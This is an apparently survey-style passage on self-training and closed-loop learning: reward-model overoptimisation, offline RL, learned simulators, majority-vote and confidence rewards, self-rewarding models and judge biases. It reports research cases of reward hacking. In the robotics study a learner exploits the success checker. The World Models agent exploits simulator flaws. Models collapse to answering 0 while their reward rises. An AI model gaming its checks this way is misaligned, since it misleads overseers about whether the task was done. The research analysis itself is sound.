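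To measure the benefit, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. They checked the answers against known solutions, so they didn't need a gold model. Panels of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers considerably less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat a plain average. The panels still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while a perfect judge could have done so for about 37%. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the results may not apply to tasks where good answers are common.

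### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues also applied their curve to the case where developers keep retraining the reward model on new comparisons. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and α and β stay constant, the retraining adds βd log k to the final gold score. Two rounds add 0.69βd, three add 1.10βd and four add 1.39βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

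*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter agent and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. At the start of each round, the gold model compared pairs of the agent's latest answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, though some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement had come by the third round.

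Retraining on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of the same size. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the newest one alone, but when the proxies had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging came close to retraining on all the comparisons.

The agent's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original agent was the most reliable choice. An agent that carried on from the previous round never recovered from its early overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The calculation by Gao and colleagues correctly predicted diminishing gains, but for an agent that carries on, which was the procedure that worked worst here. It assumes that the distances add up from round to round, as they do for such an agent.

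A closed system could also start again from the original agent, but without new judgements from the gold model it would just repeat the first round.

### An agent that can read its success criteria

Success criteria written in code do not have to extrapolate as reward models do, but they can still differ from what people asked for. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that an agent can read these criteria.

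The experiment used a simulated two-armed robot and 25 tasks from RoboDojo, a robotics benchmark. One language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the programs that moved the robot, and it did not change during the experiment. A second, Claude Opus 5.5, studied each batch of attempts and revised a library of reusable code and notes for the first. In one version, the second model received only a report of whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it also received the source code of the success criteria and a detailed score. After five rounds on five arrangements of the objects, the experimenters froze the library and tested it on 20 new arrangements of each task.

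On 16 of the tasks, the criteria did not match the written instruction. In one, the instruction was to press red buttons the number of times shown on cards, then press a blue button to confirm, but the criteria required exactly two blue presses, one after each group of red presses. The experimenters rewrote the criteria for these 16 tasks to follow the instructions and judged every test attempt by both versions. The rewritten criteria, which neither learner had seen, served as the gold measure.

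| Tasks | Criteria used for judging | Learned from success alone | Learned with the criteria visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks where criteria and instruction match | Original | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 tasks where they differ | Original | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| The same 16 tasks and the same attempts | Rewritten | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Under the original criteria, the robot with no library succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on the nine matching tasks and 8.4% on the other 16. Learning therefore helped in every case, but reading the criteria gave an advantage only where they differed from the instruction, and that advantage disappeared under the rewritten criteria.

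Huang and colleagues conclude that exposure to the criteria makes the agent fit them and not the task, but the counts support a narrower claim. Of the 165 attempts that succeeded by the original criteria when the learner could read them, 138 (84%) also passed the rewritten ones. Twenty of the 27 that failed came from the button task, where no attempt could pass both versions because one requires two blue presses and the other exactly one. The gap between the libraries closed mainly because the one learned without seeing the criteria gained 64 successes that the original criteria had rejected, 53 of them from three tasks. Reading the original criteria had helped the agent follow some arbitrary rules that no longer counted under the rewritten ones.

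One of the notes does look like deliberate exploitation of the verifier. In a sweeping task, the robot was instructed to pick up a broom. The note's advice was to carry the blocks to the dustpan by hand instead of using the broom, because the criteria checked only where the blocks and tools ended up. Five of the 17 successes on that task failed under the rewritten criteria, which required the robot to lift the broom.

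An agent can sometimes learn criteria that are hidden from it. In a tower-building task, blocks left over after failed attempts revealed the unstated requirement, and both libraries then succeeded on all 20 arrangements.

In another run on ten of the tasks, the learner read the rewritten criteria instead. Its library succeeded in 65.0% of attempts when judged by those criteria and 13.5% when judged by the original ones. The drop is so large partly because the original criteria contain extra requirements that were not available to this learner.

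The experimenters also combined each learner's libraries from ten tasks, removed notes tied to particular criteria, and tested the combined libraries on ten new tasks. In 200 attempts per condition, the robot succeeded 65 times without a library, 71 times with the library from the learner that had read the criteria, and 80 times with the other learner's library. The difference between 71 and 80 could be due to chance, but the learner that had read the criteria clearly no longer had the large lead it held on the original tasks. On two other robotics benchmarks, neither library added more than three successes.

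The main weakness is that the same researchers ran the experiment and decided what the instructions required. They manually checked every attempt on which the two versions disagreed, but a different team might have judged some of them differently.

### Learning from a fixed record of experience

An agent can also go wrong when every reward it learns from is correct. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a file of past situations, actions and rewards, and cannot try anything for itself. It estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in situation s, by moving each estimate towards

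r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward and s′ the situation that followed. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including those that nobody in the file ever took. The estimates for these actions are extrapolations, and the maximum picks out whichever is most overrated.

Suppose ten actions in a situation are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will be about 0.31 too high on average. That excess becomes part of the target for the previous situation, where the agent again takes a maximum. If every step adds the same excess and γ is 0.99, the overestimate builds up to about 30. An agent that could act would soon correct the error by trying the overrated action, but this one can learn only from the file.

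Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the effect in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019). While one agent learned to control a simulated body by trial and error, a second agent with the same learning algorithm trained on the first one's experience. The second did much worse on the same data. Only the first agent could act on its own estimates and find out where they were wrong. The paper's remedy was to train a model of which actions the recorded experience contains for each kind of situation, and to let the agent choose only among similar actions.

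Kumar, Zhou and colleagues took a different approach in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They left the agent free to consider any action but added a term to the loss that makes the estimates pessimistic:

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded).

Suppose that, in a situation with two actions, the recorded action has an estimate of 0.5 and the unrecorded one 0.9. Reducing this term pushes the unrecorded estimate down and the recorded one up, each with a strength of 0.6. The ordinary loss keeps the recorded estimate close to what the data support, but the data don't constrain the other estimate, so it falls until the agent no longer prefers that action. They proved that if the added term has enough weight, the estimated value of the agent's policy will on average be no higher than its true value. In their experiments on more complex data, the method often earned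 two to five times the return of earlier methods.

Like planning for the worst case, pessimism makes the agent avoid an excellent action that is missing from the file. It protects only against missing data, not against errors in the recorded rewards.

The same idea applies to learning from stored preferences. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that an agent trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds if the recorded comparisons have adequate coverage.

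Larger datasets have not solved the problem of accumulating errors. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park and colleagues trained standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. On difficult tasks, performance levelled off well below the maximum. They attributed this mainly to the length of the tasks, because each step adds an estimate based on another estimate. Methods that looked several steps ahead, or divided a task into shorter parts, made much better use of the data.

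### Learning inside a learned simulator

A system can learn to predict what untried actions would lead to, instead of estimating their value directly. It trains a simulator on its record and lets the agent practise there, which gives the agent unlimited experience. But the agent can then exploit any error in the simulator.

For *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of a video game in which the player, here moving at random, must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. A neural network learned to predict how the game would continue, and an agent then trained entirely on the network's predictions. The agent discovered ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. It could also sometimes make a fireball vanish as it formed by moving in a particular way, but neither method worked in the real game.

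To make such tricks less reliable, the researchers added randomness to the simulator's predictions, controlled by a number called the temperature. The score is the average number of time steps the agent survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
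| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random survives for about 210 steps in the real game, so the agent with the best simulated score had learned nothing useful. The agent that did best in the real game had the second-lowest simulated score. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it only because they tested the agents in the real game. A closed system that chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked the worst setting in the table.

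Most later systems of this kind avoid the problem by staying open to new real experience. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, trains its agent on simulated experience but keeps collecting real experience and retraining the simulator on it. If the agent finds a trick that works only in the simulator, its next real attempt produces data showing that the trick fails.

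Its successor, Dreamer 4, did without this correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a simulator of Minecraft on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent then practised only in the simulator. A penalty kept its behaviour close to that of the human players, so it stayed near situations that the recordings covered. Obtaining diamonds in the real game takes a long series of steps, and the agent managed it in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

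## Experiments in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, the standard changes with every update because the model changes. A frozen reward model, by contrast, gives the same answer the same score throughout training. Rewarding self-agreement requires no stored answers or second model, so these experiments come closer to a fully closed system than most others on language models. The researchers have the true answers but use them only to measure the model's performance.

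### Rewards for agreement and confidence

The majority-vote reward gives 1 to each solution that ends in the model's most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose the model is asked for the original price of a shirt that costs £40 after a 20% discount. The right answer is £50. Of eight solutions, four give £50, three give £48 (by adding 20% to £40) and one gives £32, so the four that give £50 get a reward of 1. Most of the experiments then subtract the group's average reward, here 0.5, and some also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. With subtraction alone, the four majority solutions end up with 0.5, which makes them more likely after training, and the others with -0.5, which makes them less likely.

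If five solutions had given the wrong answer, £48, and three the right answer, £50, the wrong solutions would have received +0.375 each and the right ones −0.625. True labels would have reversed both signs.

Other rewards measure confidence and need no vote. Let pₜ be the model's probability distribution for token t of a solution with T tokens, and let U be the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Two common rewards are

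self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) and

negative entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

In a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each has a self-certainty of 0.43 and a negative entropy of −0.94. If it instead gives that token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and negative entropy to −0.17, whether or not the token is correct.

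### Early gains and later collapse

The sharpening theorem predicts that training on such rewards will amplify the model's existing tendencies. To examine this effect, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on problems from three American school competitions and compared it with a model trained on the true answers.

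At first the majority-vote model did as well as or better than the other model. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and the rewards increasingly disagreed with the true answers. The researchers tried five rewards and adjusted the training settings for each, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even when they combined the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

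The rewards failed in different ways. One used the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token solution scores 0.35 and a hundred-token solution 0.00003, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens made answers too long, because a model can raise its average by adding predictable text, and the most predictable text is a repetition of what it has just written. Majority vote and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly, and neither collapsed within the first pass.

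He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability of the tokens as the reward. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it started with, right or wrong. More surprisingly, when they trained it on single problems for which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

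### The number of problems

Whether training collapsed depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems in each step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, although one might expect the smallest set to do the most damage. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions.

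After training on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the value after training on 512, which suggests that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. This makes majority vote more suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. When the researchers trained a model this way on 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on a separate competition.

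They also propose using the time until collapse to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their "model collapse step" is the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. It ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models, and models that collapsed later generally gained more from training on true answers. Measuring it took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs.

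He et al. say this measure needs no true answers, but their definition uses true answers to decide whether a reward is correct. A closed system therefore could not calculate its own collapse step. Its designers could use the measure beforehand to choose a model, if they had answers to the training problems.

### Results across models and subjects

Few models in a broader comparison kept even the early gains. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. They removed every problem that a model solved in none or all of 16 attempts. Leaving out the problems a model never solved should have helped majority vote.

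Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Majority vote avoided collapse only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematics. The paper's main text says majority vote succeeded with this model in both mathematics and science, but the appendix lists only the mathematics run as stable.

In one failure, a Qwen model trained on science questions with the majority-vote reward gave the final answer 0 to unrelated problems after 846 steps. For a problem about dissolving sucrose in water, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed and then answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so each received the full reward.

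Wrong labels alone don't explain this breakdown. In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues started with true labels and replaced between none and nearly all of them with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with 30% of the labels replaced as with none replaced, and the Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% replaced. Those labels stayed fixed during training, so a model that answered 0 to everything would have received almost no reward. Under majority vote, the labels change with the model's answers, so a model that always gives the same answer receives the maximum reward.

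The effect of self-training depended heavily on what the model had learned beforehand. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on majority votes brought no improvement. Rahman and colleagues then took the original version of that model, trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on written reasoning for 43,500 problems. After this, training on majority votes improved its test results, but it didn't when they fine-tuned the model on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning. They attribute the difference to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers, though the fine-tuning may have changed other things too.

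### Why wrong votes can cancel

A theory that considers one question at a time cannot explain why training on some questions corrects the answers to others. The model uses the same parameters for all questions, and each training step adds up the changes from many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes do little harm if the changes they produce point in unrelated directions.

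Their first proposition concerns sums of vectors. If B vectors have a root-mean-square length s and an average alignment ρ, then

‖v₁ + … + v_B‖² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

A hundred steps of length 1 typically end about 10 units from the start if their directions are unrelated, and 100 units away if they all go in the same direction. If the steps share even a slight common direction, it eventually accounts for most of the total distance as more steps are added.

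Now let G_true be the total change that true labels would produce in a batch of B questions, and G_vote the change that majority votes produce. Wilson and colleagues write

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E,

where E is at right angles to G_true. The number β only makes the step shorter or longer, while E sends it in the wrong direction. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority, and R the length of E divided by that of G_true. The second proposition states that

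R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

Here s_e and ρ_e are the typical size and average alignment of the sideways errors from wrong votes, and s_g and ρ_g are the same quantities for the true-label changes. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many votes are wrong, but R never falls below a certain level if ρ_e is positive.

For example, the table gives the angle between the majority-vote update and the true one when 40% of the votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, ρ_g is 0.02 and β is zero.

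| Questions in the batch | Angle if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Angle if errors are aligned (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 22° |

The proposition follows from the definitions by simple algebra, so what it implies for real models depends on how closely their errors align. In Qwen3-4B-Base, true-label changes had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The errors from majority votes had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards.

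To compare the two kinds of update, Wilson and colleagues divided the questions into halves. Even with true labels, updates from different halves are far from parallel, since much of each update is specific to its questions. They therefore estimated the cosine that would remain with unlimited questions,

c = X / √(YZ),

where X is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the true update on the other, Y the cosine between two true updates, and Z the cosine between two majority-vote updates. A value of 1 means that the expected updates point in the same direction. As a ratio of estimates, c can come out slightly above 1.

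| Model | True with true (Y) | Vote with true (X) | Corrected cosine c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

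In batches of 64 or more, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers and the majority answer was wrong. The researchers estimated that the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of these questions.

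Wilson and colleagues also corrupted true labels. If each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_true, so flipping 30% of the rewards shrinks the expected step to 40% of its size without changing its direction. When they flipped 20% at random, the corrected cosine was 1.01. When they flipped the same share by a length rule, choosing the longest correct and the shortest incorrect solutions, it was only 0.29. At about 30%, it was 1.04 with random flips and −0.13 with the length rule, so training with the rule would have pushed the model slightly away from the right direction. The 20% measurement is the most reliable because the random result at 30% was too noisy for a confidence interval.

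Confidence rewards are more like the common rule, because they favour the same kind of solution on every question. For self-certainty, the corrected cosine was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. This may help explain why self-certainty did worse than majority vote in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

The main comparison left out questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no signal there. This makes majority vote look better than it might be in practice, since it still changes the model on many of those questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the corrected cosine barely changed, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

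Second, early in training about a third of the model's solutions contained no readable final answer, and both kinds of reward gave these solutions zero. The updates may therefore agree partly because both taught the model to put its answers in a readable format. The experiment did not separate this effect from learning mathematics.

### The remaining advantage of true labels

Similar updates did not produce equally good models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward and tested it on 500 competition problems. After 20 steps, majority vote raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for true labels. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with majority vote, compared with 9.9 for true labels. Majority vote mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, while true labels improved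 the usual answer.

Training on majority votes still corrected some of the model's most common answers. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After training, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, while only 3 of the other 68 had changed from right to wrong. The model had not trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

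Doubling the number of questions per step did not clearly close the gap between the two rewards. Majority vote remained slightly behind, though the difference was within the margin of error. Wilson and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap comes from how errors build up over many steps. From step 3 to step 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The average was 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true updates.

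Keeping the original model's votes as fixed labels would prevent the labels from following the model's mistakes, but would deliver less of the true update. At step 20, the original model's votes were right on 33% of the questions and the current model's on 35%, yet the original votes delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current ones. A closed system therefore has to choose between labels that the model cannot influence and labels that suit its current answers.

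### How a shared direction can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how a slight common error could grow into collapse, and why this happens only with many problems. In a simplified model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects them all, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

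Each step trains on some of the problems. A given problem comes up less often in a larger set, so uᵢ changes at a rate proportional to 1/N. But every problem contributes to v, so v changes just as quickly in a large set as in a small one. If v drifts slightly towards +, some problems that leaned towards − may get a majority for +, and their votes then push v further towards +.

This feedback operates only while the model is undecided. With three votes per problem, the average push on a problem that gives + with probability p is proportional to

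F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is strongest at p = 0.79. A small common shift reinforces itself between 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks outside that range. The model therefore keeps a separate answer for each problem if it becomes confident in those answers quickly enough, but if there are too many problems, the shared preference takes over first.

Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

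N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F(0.79)/F(p₀))),

where δ is the initial size of the random common shift and p₀ is the starting probability of each problem's preferred answer. In simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With λ at 0.1 and p₀ at 0.62, the formula gives about 510 problems, close to the 536 that Ding found by simulation. Well below this number, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Well above it, the model gave every problem the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose to almost 1.

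Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network that had to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Ding built one version so that swapping the groups always reversed its output, so no change in its parameters could push all its answers the same way. This version never collapsed, but adding a shared bias to the output made collapse return, and nearly every run collapsed when the bias was strong enough. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a network of this kind.

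The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would fail. Predictions based on the starting network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. According to the simplest form of the theory, one network should not have collapsed, but it did in 17 of its 42 runs. A reward for keeping the two answers balanced prevented the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network instead settled on a rule unrelated to the task.

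These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues. In Ding's simplified model, a tiny common error is enough to start the process, and Wilson and colleagues found a small one in a real language model. But their runs lasted only 26 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable runs took about 1,000 steps to collapse. Ding did not test pretrained models, and nobody has yet tracked the common error in a language model from the first steps to collapse.

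The papers conflict more over repeated training on the same problems. Wilson and colleagues expect it to be harmful because errors would accumulate, but He and colleagues' safest runs used each problem 600 times. Both could be right if the harm is mostly limited to the repeated problems. In one of the 32-problem runs, the model became consistently wrong on the training problems while its test scores rose.

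### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A rise in test scores does not prove that a reward taught the model anything about correctness. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with first showing that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can become substantially more accurate when trained with random or wrong rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) lists three such rewards. One gives each solution a 1 or a 0 by coin toss, another rewards only incorrect solutions, and the third rewards solutions that match a wrong majority answer.

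The coin-toss reward is the most puzzling. A reward unrelated to the solutions makes each one more likely as often as less likely, so the expected update is zero. Any steady improvement has to come from another part of the training method. One candidate is clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one round. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so the upper limit never affects it, but the lower limit still can. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that were already likely, even when the rewards are random.

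*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are and does not exploit any information in the reward. Its training data came from sources not listed for Qwen2.5-Math. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead emphasise memorised answers, which a model may have learned if its original training data included test problems. Both effects may be real, and their importance probably differs between models and tests.

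Learning the required format can also produce a large gain. In earlier results that Wilson and colleagues collected, self-certainty training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average on two mathematics tests from 4.6% to 62.1%, compared with 65.4% when it was trained with true labels. The model could probably solve many of the problems at the start but failed to present its answers properly, since it is unlikely to have learned so much mathematics from its own confidence.

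The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' experiment with 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. The conditions were poor for wrong votes to cancel out, so cancelling may not explain the rise in test scores. Every batch consisted of the same 32 problems, and Wilson and colleagues estimated that, for this model, the common signal exceeds the question-specific part only at about 43 questions. The experiment also used a Qwen model, and even random rewards have worked on Qwen models. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the votes.

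### Choosing labels for coherence

Majority vote uses agreement between several answers to one question. Internal coherence maximisation, introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025), uses agreement between the answers to different questions. The model chooses a set of labels that predict and do not contradict one another.

The version for large datasets first has the model label every example, then removes contradictions, such as labels that rank argument A above B and also B above A. The method then divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the other groups' labels, uses the copy to relabel the group, and again removes contradictions. It then combines the new labels, trains the original model on them, and repeats the process.

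*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on true labels. It also proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. For the case with no labels at all, it only conjectures when coherence gives the same result as training on labels. It describes the full procedure, including the original pretraining, as semi-supervised.

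The example of the arguments shows the dependence on pretraining. Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C. A model that reverses every comparison gets C, B, A, which is just as consistent. Only what the model learned about good and bad arguments during pretraining can make it prefer the correct ranking.

Coherence is best at removing isolated mistakes, because a label that breaks a pattern is hard to predict from the others. But if the model makes the same mistake on many examples, the wrong labels form their own pattern, and the method may change the few correct labels to match them. Like majority vote, the method depends on the model's errors being scattered.

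### When agreement can replace correctness

Whether errors are scattered depends partly on their cause. Arithmetic slips usually lead to different wrong answers, and across questions they rarely push the model in the same direction, whereas a misunderstanding does. If a model tries to undo a 20% discount by adding 20%, it will probably make the same mistake on every question about discounts, and rewarding it for agreeing with itself on more of them would only strengthen the mistake. Common misconceptions, outdated facts and biases from the original training text are likely to cause errors of this kind.

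Rewarding agreement is most useful for a short period of training on a model that already knows the subject well. The main benefit is that a single answer from the model becomes nearly as good as a vote among many of its answers. The method is much less suitable for teaching a model something new or for training it indefinitely. It also requires answers that are easy to compare, unlike essays or advice. Some systems, such as R-Zero, use majority votes on questions the model has written, so the questions depend on the model too. Where a solution is easier to check than to find, He and colleagues had more lasting success by rewarding the model's own checks.

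Before they close the system, the designers can test whether its errors are scattered. They need true answers to a sample of the questions, and should check whether the wrong votes share a cause as well as how many there are. If 30% of the votes are wrong for unrelated reasons, training may go well, but if 10% are wrong for the same reason, it could do lasting harm. The designers also have to decide in advance how many problems to use and when to stop training, because the reward will keep rising after accuracy begins to fall.

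A closed system can still detect the crudest failure without labels. If its answers to unrelated questions all become 0, counting the distinct answers will reveal the failure. The count would not detect the failure in Ding's balanced network, whose answers stayed varied after they became unrelated to the questions.

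## Experiments in which a model judges its own open-ended work

A majority vote works only when a program can compare the answers. If someone asks how to request a pay rise, sixteen attempts will produce sixteen different pieces of advice, and counting them will not show which is best. Advice, essays and dialogue need a grader that reads each answer. In a closed system, the grader is usually a model, often the one that wrote the answer.

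### Written principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles and had a model apply them in two phases.

In the first phase, a model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against the principles, and rewrote it. If a user asked how to read a partner's private messages and the first answer explained how, the critique might point out that this helps one person spy on another, and the rewritten answer might decline and suggest talking to the partner. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

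In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the assistant learns from the reward model's scores. People's only input about harm is a page of text, which a model applies many thousands of times.

Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to assistants trained on human harm labels, and found it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the method, explains that crowdworkers often reward evasive responses to unethical requests, so an assistant trained on their choices learns to be evasive. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues changed the standard by telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the new assistant's advantage may therefore come from better instructions. The comparison doesn't show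 that a model judges harm better than a person who has the same instructions.

### One model that answers and grades

The reward model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the assistant learns from it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the grader change too. They argued that human ability may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the model it trains.

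The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and some human data. According to TechTalks' *How language models can teach themselves to follow instructions* (2024), the data came from Open Assistant, a public dataset with thousands of example instructions and answers. Some instructions have several ranked answers, which the researchers used to teach the model to grade.

Each round needs no further human judgement. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then scores them using a judging prompt. The scores are used to pair a chosen answer with a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on these pairs, and the new version writes and scores the answers in the next round.

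After three rounds, the model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Those models are now out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The ranking also depended on a version of GPT-4, which AlpacaEval uses to compare answers. This judge has different weights from Llama but may well have some of the same preferences.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the earlier methods did poorly in mathematics and has the model grade each step of a solution instead of the whole. It also describes Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues in which the model judges its own judgements as well.

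A second layer of judging can catch a careless verdict, such as one whose reasons contradict its score. But the same parameters produce both layers, so if every verdict rests on the same false belief, the second layer has no basis for correcting it. Any scheme that trains a verifier on its own signals has a version of this problem. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improvement, consider the most consequential open question in this family of methods to be whether such training escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

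*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but it models the self-reward as the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. This is one of the confidence rewards that lead to sharpening, which compounds over repeated rounds. With a reward weight of 1 and a perfect fit in each round, an answer that starts with probability 0.60 against a single alternative reaches 0.96 after three rounds. A judge is useful only when it correctly ranks the less probable of two essays higher, which this reward can never do.

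### Position, length and familiarity

Chen and colleagues trace the use of language models as judges to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that the judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. The study also measured three biases: judges favoured answers in certain positions in the prompt, longer answers, and their own answers. These biases differ considerably in how much trouble they cause a closed system.

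Position bias is the easiest judging bias to deal with. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. With A first, the judge chooses it with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. With B first, it chooses A with probability σ(−0.2), or 45%. Averaging the two log-odds, 0.8 and −0.2, recovers the true difference of 0.3. The system can measure this bias without knowing which answer is better, since a sound judge would give the same verdict in either order.

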